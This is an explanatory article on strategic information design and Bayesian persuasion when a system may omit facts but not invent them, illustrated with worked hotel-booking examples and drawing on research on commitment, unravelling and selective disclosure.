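# Strategic Information Design with Truthful Summaries

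## What is a truthful summary policy, and what game does it start?

Strategic information design is a branch of game theory that studies how an informed party chooses what to tell a decision-maker who knows less, when the decision affects them both. It applies to prosecutors, sellers, schools and software that summarizes long records. In the special case of truthful summaries, the informed party may leave facts out but may not invent any.

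Suppose a hotel booking site has two hundred true facts about a hotel, and its search page has room for three. Everything on the page must be true, but the site can choose any of 1,313,400 different sets of three facts to show a traveller before she books or moves on. *Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) models this situation with a site that picks a few pictures of each hotel out of many. Shoppers are in a similar position when they read Amazon's AI-written digests of customer reviews, the setting of an experiment in *First Impressions* (2026). The central question is how much the guarantee of truth protects the traveller.

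### The parts of the game

The *system* holds the information and decides what to show. Economists usually call it the "sender", and other authors call it the "platform", "principal" or "designer". The *chooser*, also called the "receiver", "user" or "agent", is the person who sees the summary and accepts or rejects the *item*. The item here is a hotel, but elsewhere it is a job candidate or an article.

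The chooser's *prior* is the probability she assigns to the item being good before she sees anything. Most of the models assume that the system shares this prior, so both sides know what fraction of hotels are good, but only the system knows which ones.

A *summary policy* is a rule that assigns a summary to every item that could come up, including the hotels the traveller never looks at. Those hotels matter because what she can learn from a summary depends on which other hotels would have received the same one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) treats the policy as an algorithm that takes a description of the case as input and returns a signal, possibly using randomness.

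Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, write the rule for summaries made of facts as a function from an item's full list of features to a subset with at most k members, where k is the *bandwidth*, the largest number of facts a summary may contain. On the booking page, k is 3. Nair and colleagues describe an item as a set x of attributes and require the summary z to be a subset of x, so a summary can leave out attributes but cannot include invented ones. If "pool" does not appear on the page, the hotel may have no pool, or it may have one that the site left out, and the traveller cannot tell which from the page alone.

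In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020), the system gets 1 if the chooser accepts and 0 if she rejects, whatever the item's quality. The chooser gets 1 for a right decision (accepting a good item or rejecting a bad one) and 0 for a wrong one. These payoffs are a fairly good fit for a hotel-booking site that earns its income from commission. Both sides gain when she books a good hotel, so their interests conflict only over bad ones. Guo and Spiess instead study a designer who shares the decision-maker's aims, as when hospital software picks out the lines of a patient's file that a doctor most needs.

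### From a summary to a decision

Suppose that 100 hotels match a search and 30 of them are good, so the traveller's prior is 30 per cent. The words "renovated last year" appear on the pages of 24 good hotels and 16 poor ones. If she opens a page and finds those words, her *posterior*, the probability she now gives to the hotel being good, is 24/40, or 60 per cent. If the words are missing, her posterior is 6/60, or 10 per cent, because only 6 of the other 60 hotels are good.

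Bayes' rule is the same count in terms of probabilities. With s for the summary,

P(good | s) = P(s | good) × P(good) / [P(s | good) × P(good) + P(s | poor) × P(poor)].

Here P(s | good) is 24/30 and P(s | poor) is 16/70, so the numerator is 0.24, the denominator is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.4, and the result is 0.6, as before.

To do this calculation, the traveller needs to know how often the words on the page appear for good hotels and for poor ones, which depends on the summary policy as well as on the hotels. A *sophisticated* chooser knows the policy and draws conclusions from what it left out. A *naive* chooser takes in the facts but ignores that somebody selected them. Models differ on what a naive chooser assumes about the missing facts. In Nair and colleagues' model, she treats the facts on the page as if they were everything there is to know about the hotel. In Guo and Spiess's, she fills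 the gaps with her best guess, given the facts she can see and what she knows about hotels in general.

Once the traveller has a posterior, she chooses her *best response*, the action with the highest average payoff given what the other player does. She gets 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. At a posterior of 60 per cent, booking gives her 0.6 on average and passing gives her 0.4, so she books. At 10 per cent she passes. She would also pass if she had only her prior.

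The cut-off of one half depends on the payoffs. Suppose a good stay is worth 1, a bad stay −3 and no booking 0. If her posterior probability of a good stay is p, booking has an expected value of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 75 per cent. With this higher cut-off, the words "renovated last year" no longer persuade her to book.

The system has best responses too. Given how the traveller reacts to each possible page, the system does best by showing a true summary of the hotel that leads to a booking, if one exists.

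### Who commits, and when

The posterior of 60 per cent depends on an assumption about the site's behaviour. Suppose that 14 more of the poor hotels were renovated last year, and that the site's policy is to leave this off their pages. Showing it would be truthful, and might gain the site a booking on any one of those pages. But if the site shows it on all 14, the words appear on 54 pages, only 24 of them for good hotels, and the posterior falls to 44 per cent. A traveller with the simple payoffs who realises this will not book. The posterior stays at 60 per cent only if she can count on the site to leave the words off those 14 pages.

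*Commitment* means fixing a rule before learning the particular case, so that the other side can see the rule and rely on it. Either side may be able to commit, or neither. Hoefer and colleagues define all three possibilities with the same players, payoffs and evidence, so they differ only in who moves first.

**The system commits first.** *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019) breaks this timing into six steps. The system picks a policy, and the chooser learns which policy it is. Chance determines what the item is like, and the policy then produces a summary, partly by chance if the policy is random. The chooser reads the summary and then acts. One of Kamenica's examples is a school's grading policy. The school may already know each student's ability when it decides how to grade, as long as employers know how ability translates into grades and there are enough students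 to make the overall distribution of ability predictable.

This is the timing of Bayesian persuasion, a line of work that goes back to *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which generalised an earlier model by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo. It requires the chooser to know the policy, which is demanding, since few travellers have ever seen a booking site's policy. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) separates the case in which she knows the policy from one in which she interacts with the system repeatedly and has to infer the policy from experience. In the second case, the system has to weigh what it gains by hiding information against the need for a policy that people can learn.

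**The chooser commits first.** She fixes a decision rule, and the system knows the rule when it decides what to show. Hoefer and colleagues give the example of a company that sets a test and binds itself to hire a candidate who does well. The commitment need not be a pledge, however. Nair and colleagues have in mind a user whose habits change slowly and a fast system that can infer them and react. If a traveller books whenever a page shows a pool and free breakfast, the site's best response is to show the pool and the breakfast for every hotel that has both. In their notation her rule h turns a summary z into 1 (accept) or −1 (reject), and for each item x the system picks

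the z that maximises h(z), subject to z ⊆ x and k₁ ≤ |z| ≤ k₂,

where k₁ and k₂ are the smallest and largest numbers of facts that a summary may contain.

The two sides need less knowledge here than in Bayesian persuasion. In the standard persuasion model, the system knows what the chooser values, and both know how common each kind of item is. In Nair and colleagues' model, the system needs to know only the chooser's rule, and the chooser has only a sample of past items and their outcomes. This set-up reverses the roles in *strategic classification*, the study of how to learn a decision rule when the people it judges change or hide their features in response. The field takes its name from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), in which the learner publishes its rule and the people it judges respond. Economists use the term Stackelberg game for any game in which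 one player commits and the other then responds.

**Neither side commits.** The system sees the particular hotel and shows whatever best serves its own interests, given how the traveller will read the page. She reads the page knowing this. The predicted outcome is an equilibrium, which is a pair of rules, one for each player, that are best responses to each other. The oldest of the three lines of work, on the disclosure of evidence that nobody can forge, uses this timing. It began with Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

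### Three meanings of "truthful"

The word "truthful" is common to all of these models and does not always stand for the same thing.

A summary is truthful in the plainest sense, *literal truth*, if every fact it states is true of the item. Grossman counts a seller who says nothing as making a truthful disclosure, and also one who describes a one-ounce diamond as weighing at least half an ounce. In his formal version, the seller names a set of possible qualities, which need only include the real one. A literally true summary can therefore omit facts and be vague about those it includes. For example, "within an hour of the airport" is true of a hotel ten minutes away and of one fifty-nine minutes away. In the models of facts and evidence, a *truthful summary* is one that meets this standard, whatever it omits. Nair and colleagues justify the assumption by legal obligations, business practice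 and consumer expectations, and add that a site that distorts its facts is unlikely to do well for long.

A summary can also be *true to the policy*, meaning what the known policy makes it mean. A badge with the single word "Recommended" states no fact that anyone could check. But if the site gives the badge to 24 of the 30 good hotels and 16 of the 70 poor ones, and the traveller knows this, the badge means "60 per cent likely to be good". More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that, under commitment, the choice of policy establishes what the messages mean. The standard is calibration. As Kamenica explains it, across all the cases in which the chooser held a certain belief, the share of good items should match that belief.

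Finally, a summary may be *complete*, meaning that it omits no fact that would have changed what the chooser does. Completeness has to be defined by the decision because a page with three places cannot hold two hundred facts.

A summary can be literally true and still badly incomplete. Suppose a hotel's page on a travel site truthfully lists a rooftop pool, free breakfast and a beach five minutes away. The site also knows that builders start work next door at seven every morning, but the page doesn't mention it. Suppose a traveller values the pool at 2, the breakfast at 1, the beach at 3, the building noise at −9 and the remaining facts at 0. The values of the facts on the page add up to 6, while the values of all the facts add up to −3. She books the hotel, but would not have done so had she known about the builders.

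Whether the page is true to the policy depends on what the policy was. Suppose the site has announced that a noise warning takes one of the three places whenever there is building work nearby. A page without a warning then means that there is no building work, so by leaving the warning out the site has broken its own rule, even though every fact it shows is true. If the announced policy was instead to show each hotel's three most attractive facts, the page is exactly what that policy produces. A traveller who knows this policy learns nothing from the silence about noise. If 2 in 100 such hotels have builders next door, she puts the risk at 2 in 100, and over many bookings she is right. Her belief is well calibrated, but she still doesn't know that this hotel is one of the two, which is the fact that matters for her booking.

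In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2020) distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of the words, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets them. A lie therefore need not deceive. For example, a site that labels every hotel "our top choice" says something false about nearly all of them, but doesn't mislead readers who know it does this. Deception also doesn't require a lie. In Guo and Spiess's proposal, features copied from the record remain correct even when a language model picks which ones to show, which no one can generally guarantee for a summary the model writes itself. But Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other aims could still deceive people by failing to highlight the most relevant features.

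Grossman distinguishes between the laws that enforce these standards. Anti-fraud laws forbid a seller to lie, while disclosure laws require a seller to state particular facts. The page with the pool, the breakfast and the beach passes a test for false statements alone. The seller would have to mention the builders only if the law required disclosure of building work.

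## How can a system that tells no lies steer a choice?

A site that doesn't mention the builders next door benefits from what the traveller doesn't know. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the site faces a sophisticated traveller, who is harder to steer because she knows its summary policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a site can still steer her. In their model, the site can commit to any policy and attach any message to any hotel, so it has more freedom than a site that can only show facts from the hotel's record.

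### One hotel and one badge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is about a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the full result to a judge. The same numbers work for hotels. As before, 30 hotels in 100 are good, and the traveller books if her posterior probability that a hotel is good is at least 0.5. The site earns a commission on every booking and can show her only a "Recommended" badge.

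Without badges she passes on every hotel, because her prior is only 0.3. If the site puts the badge on the good hotels alone, she books those 30. If it puts the badge on all 100, she learns nothing from it and again books none. The site does best with a policy in between. It gives the badge to all 30 good hotels and to each poor hotel with probability 3/7, which comes to 30 of the 70. Her posterior on seeing the badge is then

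0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

That is just enough, if she books when she is indifferent, as the model assumes. She books 60 hotels in 100.

The traveller gains nothing from this policy. She is right 70 times in 100, booking 30 good hotels and passing over 40 poor ones, but she would be right just as often if she never booked. With full information she would be right every time. Yet nobody has deceived her, because she knows that half of the hotels with a badge are good.

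She passes on a hotel only when she is certain it is poor, because the site has no reason to withhold the badge from a good one. When she books, she is indifferent between booking and passing, because otherwise the site could give the badge to a few more poor hotels and she would still book. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove versions of both properties for a wide class of cases.

The site can also steer a traveller who has more to lose. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for a good stay and −3 for a bad one, her cut-off is 0.75. The site then gives the badge to the 30 good hotels and 10 poor ones, and she books all 40. Her total payoff is 30 × 1 − 10 × 3 = 0, the same as if she had stayed at home. In general, when her cut-off c is above her prior μ₀, the site can get her to book a share μ₀/c of the hotels.

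These results assume that the traveller has an accurate prior, knows the policy, applies Bayes' rule correctly and knows her own payoffs exactly, as *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) notes. If she needed a probability slightly above 50 per cent to book, she would pass on every hotel with a badge, and bookings would fall from 60 per cent to zero. The site can protect itself by giving the badge to fewer poor hotels. Suppose she might take any action whose payoff is within 0.1 of the best one. At a posterior p, booking beats passing by 2p − 1, so the site can count on her to book once p is above 0.55, which gives a booking rate of nearly 0.3/0.55, or 54.5 per cent. If all her mistakes favoured the site, she would book at 0.45, and the rate would be 66.7 per cent.

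Chen and Lin prove that small imprecision makes only a small difference in either direction, as long as each action is the chooser's unique best choice in some state of the world. Without that condition, the system can lose its entire guaranteed payoff. In their counterexample, the chooser never strictly prefers the action the system wants, and the guaranteed payoff drops from one half to zero.

### The concave envelope

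There are infinitely many policies, but Kamenica and Gentzkow found a way to search them all at once. The site's payoff depends on a policy only through the posteriors it produces, and those posteriors must average to the prior. In the example, 60 per cent of hotels leave the traveller at 0.5 and 40 per cent leave her at 0, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. In symbols, if τ(μ) is the share of cases in which her posterior is μ, then

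Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀.

This is the only restriction. For any set of posteriors with the right average, some policy produces it. To find that policy, let μₛ(ω) be the probability she gives to quality ω after message s. The site should send s to hotels of quality ω with probability

π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω).

For poor hotels and the badge, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before. The site never needs more messages than the traveller has actions. If two messages both lead her to book, the site can merge them into one recommendation that she will still want to follow.

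Let v(μ) be the site's average payoff when she holds the posterior μ and acts in her own best interest. In the example, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. The site chooses a set of posteriors that average to the prior μ₀, so as to maximise the average of v(μ). On a graph, this means picking points on the curve v, joining them with a straight line and finding the line's height at the prior. The greatest height it can reach at each prior is the *concave envelope* V, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. Here V(μ) = 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 after that, so V(0.3) = 0.6.

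The site's gain from persuasion is V(μ₀) − v(μ₀). Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the system can get at most V(μ₀) from any form of communication with the same chooser, whether or not it can commit. No site could therefore persuade this traveller to book more than 60 hotels in 100.

The method still works if the traveller has another source of information, but v then has to average over what she might learn from it. Suppose a friend gives her a tip on each hotel, and the tip is right 60 per cent of the time, whether the hotel is good or poor. The tip alone would never lead her to book, because a favourable one raises her posterior only from 30 to 39 per cent. But an unfavourable tip lowers her posterior for a hotel with the badge from 50 to 40 per cent, so she doesn't book it. Her bookings would fall from 60 to 30.

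If the site expects this, it does best by giving the badge to the 30 good hotels and only 20 poor ones. A hotel with a badge then has a 60 per cent chance of being good. An unfavourable tip lowers that to 50 per cent, and she still books. The site gets 50 bookings, and she is right 80 times in 100 instead of 70. Her friend's advice never changes her decision, but she still gains from it because the site has to allow for it.

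This calculation assumes that the site knows how reliable the friend is. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) drops that assumption for a chooser with two actions. The system cannot see or control her other sources and learns about them only from her actions. It experiments for a while and then fixes a policy. Under some regularity conditions, its total loss over T rounds, compared with knowing her sources from the start, grows no faster than T^(3/4). The bound on the average loss per round therefore shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

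### When persuasion gains nothing

The site gains nothing from persuasion when the envelope touches the curve at the prior. In the simplest case, the traveller would book anyway. If 60 hotels in 100 are good, she books all of them without any badge, and information could only reduce the site's bookings.

Now suppose she books more nights the surer she is, and the site earns √μ, where μ is her posterior. If the site shows nothing, it earns √0.3, or about 0.55. If it reveals everything, it earns 1 on the good hotels and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.3. The curve is concave, so it is its own envelope, and no policy earns more than showing nothing. If the site earned μ² instead, the curve would be convex and full disclosure would be the best policy, earning 0.3 on average, compared with 0.09 for showing nothing.

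Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which the system's interests determine which of these two extremes it should choose. A politician wants to match a policy to the socially best one, ω, and a lobbyist wants αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a policy more extreme than any that could be socially best. The lobbyist should fund a study that reveals everything if α is above one half, and no study if α is below one half. The choice depends on how much the lobbyist's preferred policy changes with ω, which α measures, and not on how extreme ω* is.

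These results assume that both sides start from the same prior. Alonso and Câmara (2016) drop that assumption in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. In their example, a politician can run a policy experiment in the hope that a bureaucrat will work harder. The bureaucrat's effort is a concave function of his expectations, so with a shared prior no experiment can help. With different priors that argument fails, because the bureaucrat's posteriors average to his prior only when the average is calculated using that prior. Suppose a site earns exactly μ, so no policy helps it under a shared prior. If the traveller thinks 30 per cent of hotels are good and the site thinks 50 per cent, the site earns 0.3 by staying silent but expects to earn 0.5 from full disclosure.

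### Choosing between two hotels

A site usually sells several hotels and cares which one the traveller books. Suppose there are two hotels, and each is independently of type H, M or L with equal probability. The traveller values H at 2, M at 1 and L at 0, but only M pays the site a commission, which is 1. She will book one of the two. With no information, she picks either one, and on average she gets 1 and the site gets 1/3. With full information, she picks the better one, which raises her average to 13/9 but leaves the site's at 1/3.

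The site can do better by recommending M whenever there is one, and otherwise the better hotel, with a coin toss when the two are of the same type. All the possible cases are these:

| Types of the two hotels | Chance | Site recommends | Worth to her | Worth of the other hotel | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and M | 1/9 | either | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M and H | 2/9 | M | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| M and L | 2/9 | M | 1 | 0 | 1 |
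| H and H | 1/9 | either | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| H and L | 2/9 | H | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| L and L | 1/9 | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 11/9 | 7/9 | 5/9 |

She knows from the policy that the site sometimes sends her to an M when she could have had an H. She should still follow the recommendation if the recommended hotel is worth at least as much to her, on average, as the other one. This is the *persuasion constraint*. Taking the lines of the table in order, the recommended hotel is worth (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 0)/9 = 11/9 to her, and the other is worth (1 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 0)/9 = 7/9. So the recommendation is persuasive, and the site earns 5/9. No policy could earn more, because in the other 4/9 of cases there is no M to sell.

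The traveller ends up with 11/9, which is more than she would have without information but less than the 13/9 she would have with full information. The whole difference of 2/9 comes from the second line, where the site steers her away from an H.

However, her gain over having no information depends on the site favoring her in cases where its choice doesn't affect its commission. This example is adapted from one about a stockbroker in Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*. Their broker recommends the M stock if exactly one of the two is an M, and otherwise picks at random. The commission is again 5/9, the best the system can get. But with the payoffs above, the recommended item and the other one would each be worth exactly 1 to the client, no more than with no information. Dughmi and Xu make M worth slightly more than 1, so that she has a reason to follow the advice.

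Steering can also serve the client's interests. In Dughmi and Xu's example, the M stocks are the only ones with good long-term returns, and the broker steers a short-sighted investor towards them.

### Many items

For any number of items, the best policy is the solution of a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let θ be a complete description of all the items and λ(θ) its probability. Let φ(θ, i) be the chance that the policy recommends item i in that case, and sᵢ(θ) and rᵢ(θ) what item i is then worth to the system and the chooser. The system has to

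maximise Σ λ(θ) φ(θ, i) sᵢ(θ), summed over all θ and i,

subject to Σ λ(θ) φ(θ, i) rᵢ(θ) ≥ Σ λ(θ) φ(θ, i) rⱼ(θ), summed over θ, for every pair i and j,

where the chances φ(θ, i) add up to 1 for each θ. The second line is the persuasion constraint. Computers solve linear programs quickly, and commitment is what makes the problem this easy. Without it, as Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, prove, even approximating the system's best equilibrium payoff is in general NP-hard, which means that no fast method is likely to exist.

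The program's size is a problem. With twenty hotels of three possible types, there are 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, and the program needs twenty probabilities for each. Dughmi and Xu asked when there is a shortcut.

If the items are independent and all have the same chances of being each type, the best policy can treat them alike. To evaluate such a policy, we need only the mix of types among recommended items and the mix among the rest. Dughmi and Xu noticed that this makes the problem resemble an auction, with items as the bidders and a recommendation as the prize. Known auction methods can therefore find the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the number of items and types.

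Dughmi and Xu also give a simpler policy that labels each item "high" or "low" without looking at the others. With the two hotels, it could label every M high, every L low, and each H high or low by coin toss. A hotel labelled high is then worth 4/3 to the traveller on average and one labelled low 2/3, so she takes a high one if there is one. At least one hotel is labelled high three times in four, and a hotel with that label is an M two times in three, so the site earns 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, slightly less than 5/9. Dughmi and Xu prove that such a policy always earns at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, about 63 per cent, if no payoffs are negative. Separate sellers could therefore earn at least that share of what one site that sees everything could, without coordinating.

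If the items are independent but have different chances, the analogy with auctions no longer holds. Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the system's best average payoff is then #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult combinatorial puzzle. They leave open whether a system could still produce the right recommendation in each case without computing that average. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) gives an approximation for when the system may use only k different messages. Its algorithm first looks for a good set of k items, then uses each message to recommend one of them. The second step again introduces the factor 1 − 1/e.

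Finally, the items may depend on each other in any way, as hotels do when a festival fills the town. Dughmi and Xu's method for this case needs only a supply of example cases drawn from the prior. The system mixes the actual case in with the examples, solves the linear program for that sample and gives the solution's recommendation for the actual case. With payoffs on a scale from −1 to 1, the system's payoff falls at most ε short of the best possible, and the chooser loses at most ε by following the advice. The proof requires (256n²/ε⁴) log(4n/ε) cases for n items, which is about 45 million for two hotels and an ε of 0.1.

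Dughmi and Xu also show that no method with a fixed limit on the number of examples can guarantee advice that is both exactly persuasive and close to the best payoff. A limited sample cannot distinguish two almost identical priors, and a recommendation that is barely persuasive under one may fail under the other.

### A system that does not know the chooser

The one-hotel policy has the same weakness. Suppose that 29 hotels in 100 are good but the site believes that 30 are. If it gives the badge to 3/7 of the poor hotels as well as all the good ones, only 48.8 per cent of the hotels with a badge are good, and a traveller who knows the true figure books nothing.

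*Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2024) shows that a system that doesn't know the choosers' prior can learn it from the actions of one chooser after another and reach a policy close to the best. In the hotel example, bookings could reveal the prior. If the site gives the badge to every good hotel and to a share b of the poor ones, the traveller books only if her prior probability that the hotel is good is at least b/(1 + b). Each response to a different b narrows the range of possible priors.

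The designer in Rosenthal's *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) is more cautious and starts from existing data. The designer knows what the chooser wants and how often people like her chose each action, but not what information they had. It treats every prior that could have produced those choices as possible and plans for the least favourable one. Suppose 40 per cent of past decisions were bookings. Each booking required a posterior of at least 0.5, so the prior must be at least 0.2. If the site gives the badge to every good hotel and a quarter of the poor ones, at least 40 per cent of decisions will again be bookings. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) distinguishes this worst-case approach from one in which the designer assigns a probability to each possible prior, and, like Li and Lin, uses learning instead.

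A system may also be unsure of the chooser's preferences. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, assume that the system knows each of her payoffs only to within a small interval. In almost all cases, this uncertainty only slightly reduces what the system can achieve. In the one-hotel example, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the highest share of bookings the system can achieve from 60 to 58.8 per cent.

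But they also describe an exception, in which a recruiter can reject a candidate or offer her a short or long contract. The candidate is qualified with probability one half, and a long contract is worth 1 to her and a short one 0.1. If the recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate, she can reveal everything and expect a payoff of 0.5. If he likes the long contract even slightly less, he never offers it, and she gets less than 0.1.

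*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) studies a system that knows neither the prior nor the chooser's payoffs. After each round, the system sees only what the item was like and what the chooser did. The goal is a learning method whose total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round approaches zero.

### A chooser who does not know the policy

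A traveller who doesn't know the policy may discount what the site shows her. *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State* (Brown and Nadendla, 2020) models a chooser who, instead of using Bayes' rule, averages her own belief with the one the system reports, weighting the system's by how much she trusts it. If she weights the two equally, a badge that means 50 per cent raises her belief from 30 per cent to only 40, and she doesn't book. To get her to book, a truthful site would have to make the badge mean 70 per cent, by giving it to only about 13 poor hotels. She would then be right about 87 times in 100, so her distrust would benefit her.

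A site that is free to exaggerate could instead report 70 per cent and change nothing else. Brown and Nadendla find that a user's partial trust can lead a system to distort its reports, even when it aims to get her the option it estimates is best for her. If she trusts it fully, it has no reason to distort them.

Alternatively, she can learn from experience how informative a badge is. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a chooser who does this while the system, no longer bound by any commitment, may change its policy from round to round. It measures her learning by her *regret*, the amount by which the best fixed way of responding to each message would have beaten her actual choices. If her total regret after T rounds is R, the system can use one fixed policy to secure an average payoff at most about √(R/T) below the classic value (0.6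 in the one-hotel example).

Whether it can get more than that depends on how she learns. Some learning methods meet a stricter standard, *no swap regret*, which means that in hindsight she could not have gained noticeably by replacing one action with another every time she took it after a given message. Against such a chooser, the system can exceed the classic value by at most about R/T, where R is now her swap regret, even if it knows her method and keeps changing its policy. If her swap regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, then, ignoring constants, the system might fall short of the classic value by 0.1 but could exceed it by only 0.01.

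Ordinary low regret does not protect her in the same way, because it only means that no fixed way of responding would have done much better over the whole period. A system can exploit this by changing its policy along the way. Lin and Chen construct a persuasion problem in which the chooser favours whatever has worked best on average so far, and the system gains significantly more from her than it could from a chooser who knew its policy.

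## What changes when the system may omit facts but not invent them?

A booking site that may not invent facts can still put a "Recommended" badge on any hotel, but it can print "rooftop pool" only for a hotel that has one, so the ban rules out some of the site's policies. How much the traveller gains depends mostly on whether the site or the traveller can commit to a strategy, and on whether the site may leave a page blank.

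### When silence gives everything away

Suppose an inspector has given every hotel a score from 0 to 10, and all eleven scores are equally common. The site can print a hotel's true score or leave it out, and it earns more when the traveller expects a higher score. She knows the site has all the scores. Neither side commits to anything.

If the site printed no scores, she would expect a 5 everywhere, so the site would do better to print every score of 6 or more. A missing score would then mean something from 0 to 5, or 2.5 on average, so the site would also gain by printing the 3s, 4s and 5s. That leaves 0 to 2, with an average of 1, so the site would print the 2s. The remaining scores average 0.5, so it would print the 1s as well, and a missing score could only mean 0.

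This is the *unravelling* argument of Grossman and Milgrom. The traveller learns everything, even though the site doesn't have to tell her anything. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) attributes the result to the seller's inability to commit. The earlier site that earned √μ did best by showing nothing. If it cannot commit to that, it will show proof whenever a hotel is good. The traveller then infers that a hotel is poor when the site shows nothing, and the site's average falls from 0.55 to 0.3.

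The unravelling argument requires the traveller to treat every gap as bad news, which economists have tested in the laboratory, and to be sure that the site had a score to show. Haghtalab and colleagues credit Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with showing that unravelling breaks down if the buyer is unsure whether the seller is informed. Suppose the inspector has visited only half of the hotels, and the others are just as good on average. A missing score may now mean only that the inspector did not visit. In equilibrium the site prints scores of 5 and above and hides the rest. The traveller expects about 4.1 from a hotel without a score, so the worst hotels benefit from being mixed in with the unvisited ones.

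### Room for only one fact

Unravelling also requires enough space to disclose all the relevant facts. A hotel can report an inspector's score in one number, but it cannot fit two hundred facts into three places on the page. Milgrom studied a seller who has several pieces of data and may reveal only a fixed number of them. Haghtalab and colleagues report that the seller in this model always reveals the most favourable ones. The buyer can infer that the hidden data are no better than what she sees, but not how much worse they are.

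If the site must leave most facts out, someone could restrict which ones it leaves out. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, find that in some circumstances, giving an informed party less freedom to choose what to disclose makes the disclosures more informative and improves decisions. Antic and Chakraborty (2022), in *Selected Facts*, describe how this can work when each fact is either favourable or unfavourable. The reader puts the facts in a fixed order, and if she is shown the fourth one, she concludes that the first three were unfavourable.

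For example, suppose that of 100 hotels, 25 are both quiet and clean, 25 are only quiet, 25 are only clean and 25 are neither. The page has room for one fact. A stay at a hotel with both qualities is worth 3 to the traveller, and a stay anywhere else is worth −2. If the site prints whichever favourable fact it chooses, 75 hotels will show one, but only 25 of them are both quiet and clean. Booking all 75 would give her a total of 25 × 3 − 50 × 2 = −25, so she books nothing.

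Suppose she reads the page in a fixed order, with noise first, and takes "clean" to mean that the hotel is not quiet. The site then does best to print "quiet" wherever it is true. The word appears on 50 pages, 25 of them for hotels with both qualities, and booking all 50 gives her 25 × 3 − 25 × 2 = 25. The site gets 50 bookings instead of none. Putting cleanliness first would work equally well, as long as she and the site used the same order.

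A regulator could impose such an order, but its value would depend on which facts it favoured. If every hotel had to use its one place to report the colour of its carpets, the traveller would learn nothing useful.

The rule that a seller shows its best fact has exceptions too. Antic and Chakraborty consider a system that always wants acceptance and a chooser who accepts if the average of all the facts is high enough. In the system's best equilibrium, it sometimes withholds its strongest fact. A hotel that would get the booking anyway can show a weaker fact, which makes that fact more persuasive for hotels that have nothing better. Their paper is an unfinished draft that states this result, with the proof to come in a later version.

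### Three kinds of hotel, three games

To compare the effects of commitment, Hoefer and colleagues represent the evidence as a graph. The possible kinds of item are on one side and the possible messages on the other, and a line joins each kind to every message it can truthfully send. A policy divides each kind among its lines. Let φ(θ, σ) be the share of all hotels that are of kind θ and show message σ. For each θ, these shares add up to the total share of that kind. The traveller, who minds both sorts of mistake equally, books on message σ if

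Σ φ(θ, σ) over the good kinds ≥ Σ φ(θ, σ) over the poor kinds.

For example, a site might list 100 hotels of three kinds. Thirty have a pool and no bar, and are good. Fifty have both and twenty have only a bar, and all seventy are poor because the bars are noisy. The site must show exactly one true fact about each hotel, so it has a choice only for the fifty with both amenities.

In the first case, *neither side commits*. The traveller never books when the site shows "bar", since no good hotel has one. If there were any chance that she would book on seeing "pool", the site would show it for all 80 hotels that have one. Only 30 of those (37.5 per cent) are good, so she doesn't book on seeing "pool" either. The site therefore gets no bookings, and she makes the right decision 70 times in 100, since she is right to pass on the poor hotels but wrong to pass on the good ones.

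If *the system commits*, it can promise to show the bar at 20 of the 50 hotels that have both. "Pool" then appears on 60 pages, half of them for good hotels, and she books all 60. "Pool" works like the badge in the last section, although every page is literally true. She is again right 70 times in 100.

If *the chooser commits*, the best of her four simple rules is to book nothing, which makes her right 70 times in 100. Booking only on "pool" makes her right 50 times, because the site shows the pool wherever it can. Booking on either fact makes her right 30 times, and booking only on "bar" makes her wrong every time. Tossing a coin after some messages wouldn't help, because Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein proved that some rule without randomness is always among the best.

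A naive traveller who takes "pool" to mean "good" is right only 50 times in 100, and would do better to ignore the site. A site designed to help her could make her right every time by showing "pool" for the 30 good hotels and "bar" for the others. One fact per page is therefore enough, so her mistakes come from the site's goals rather than a lack of space.

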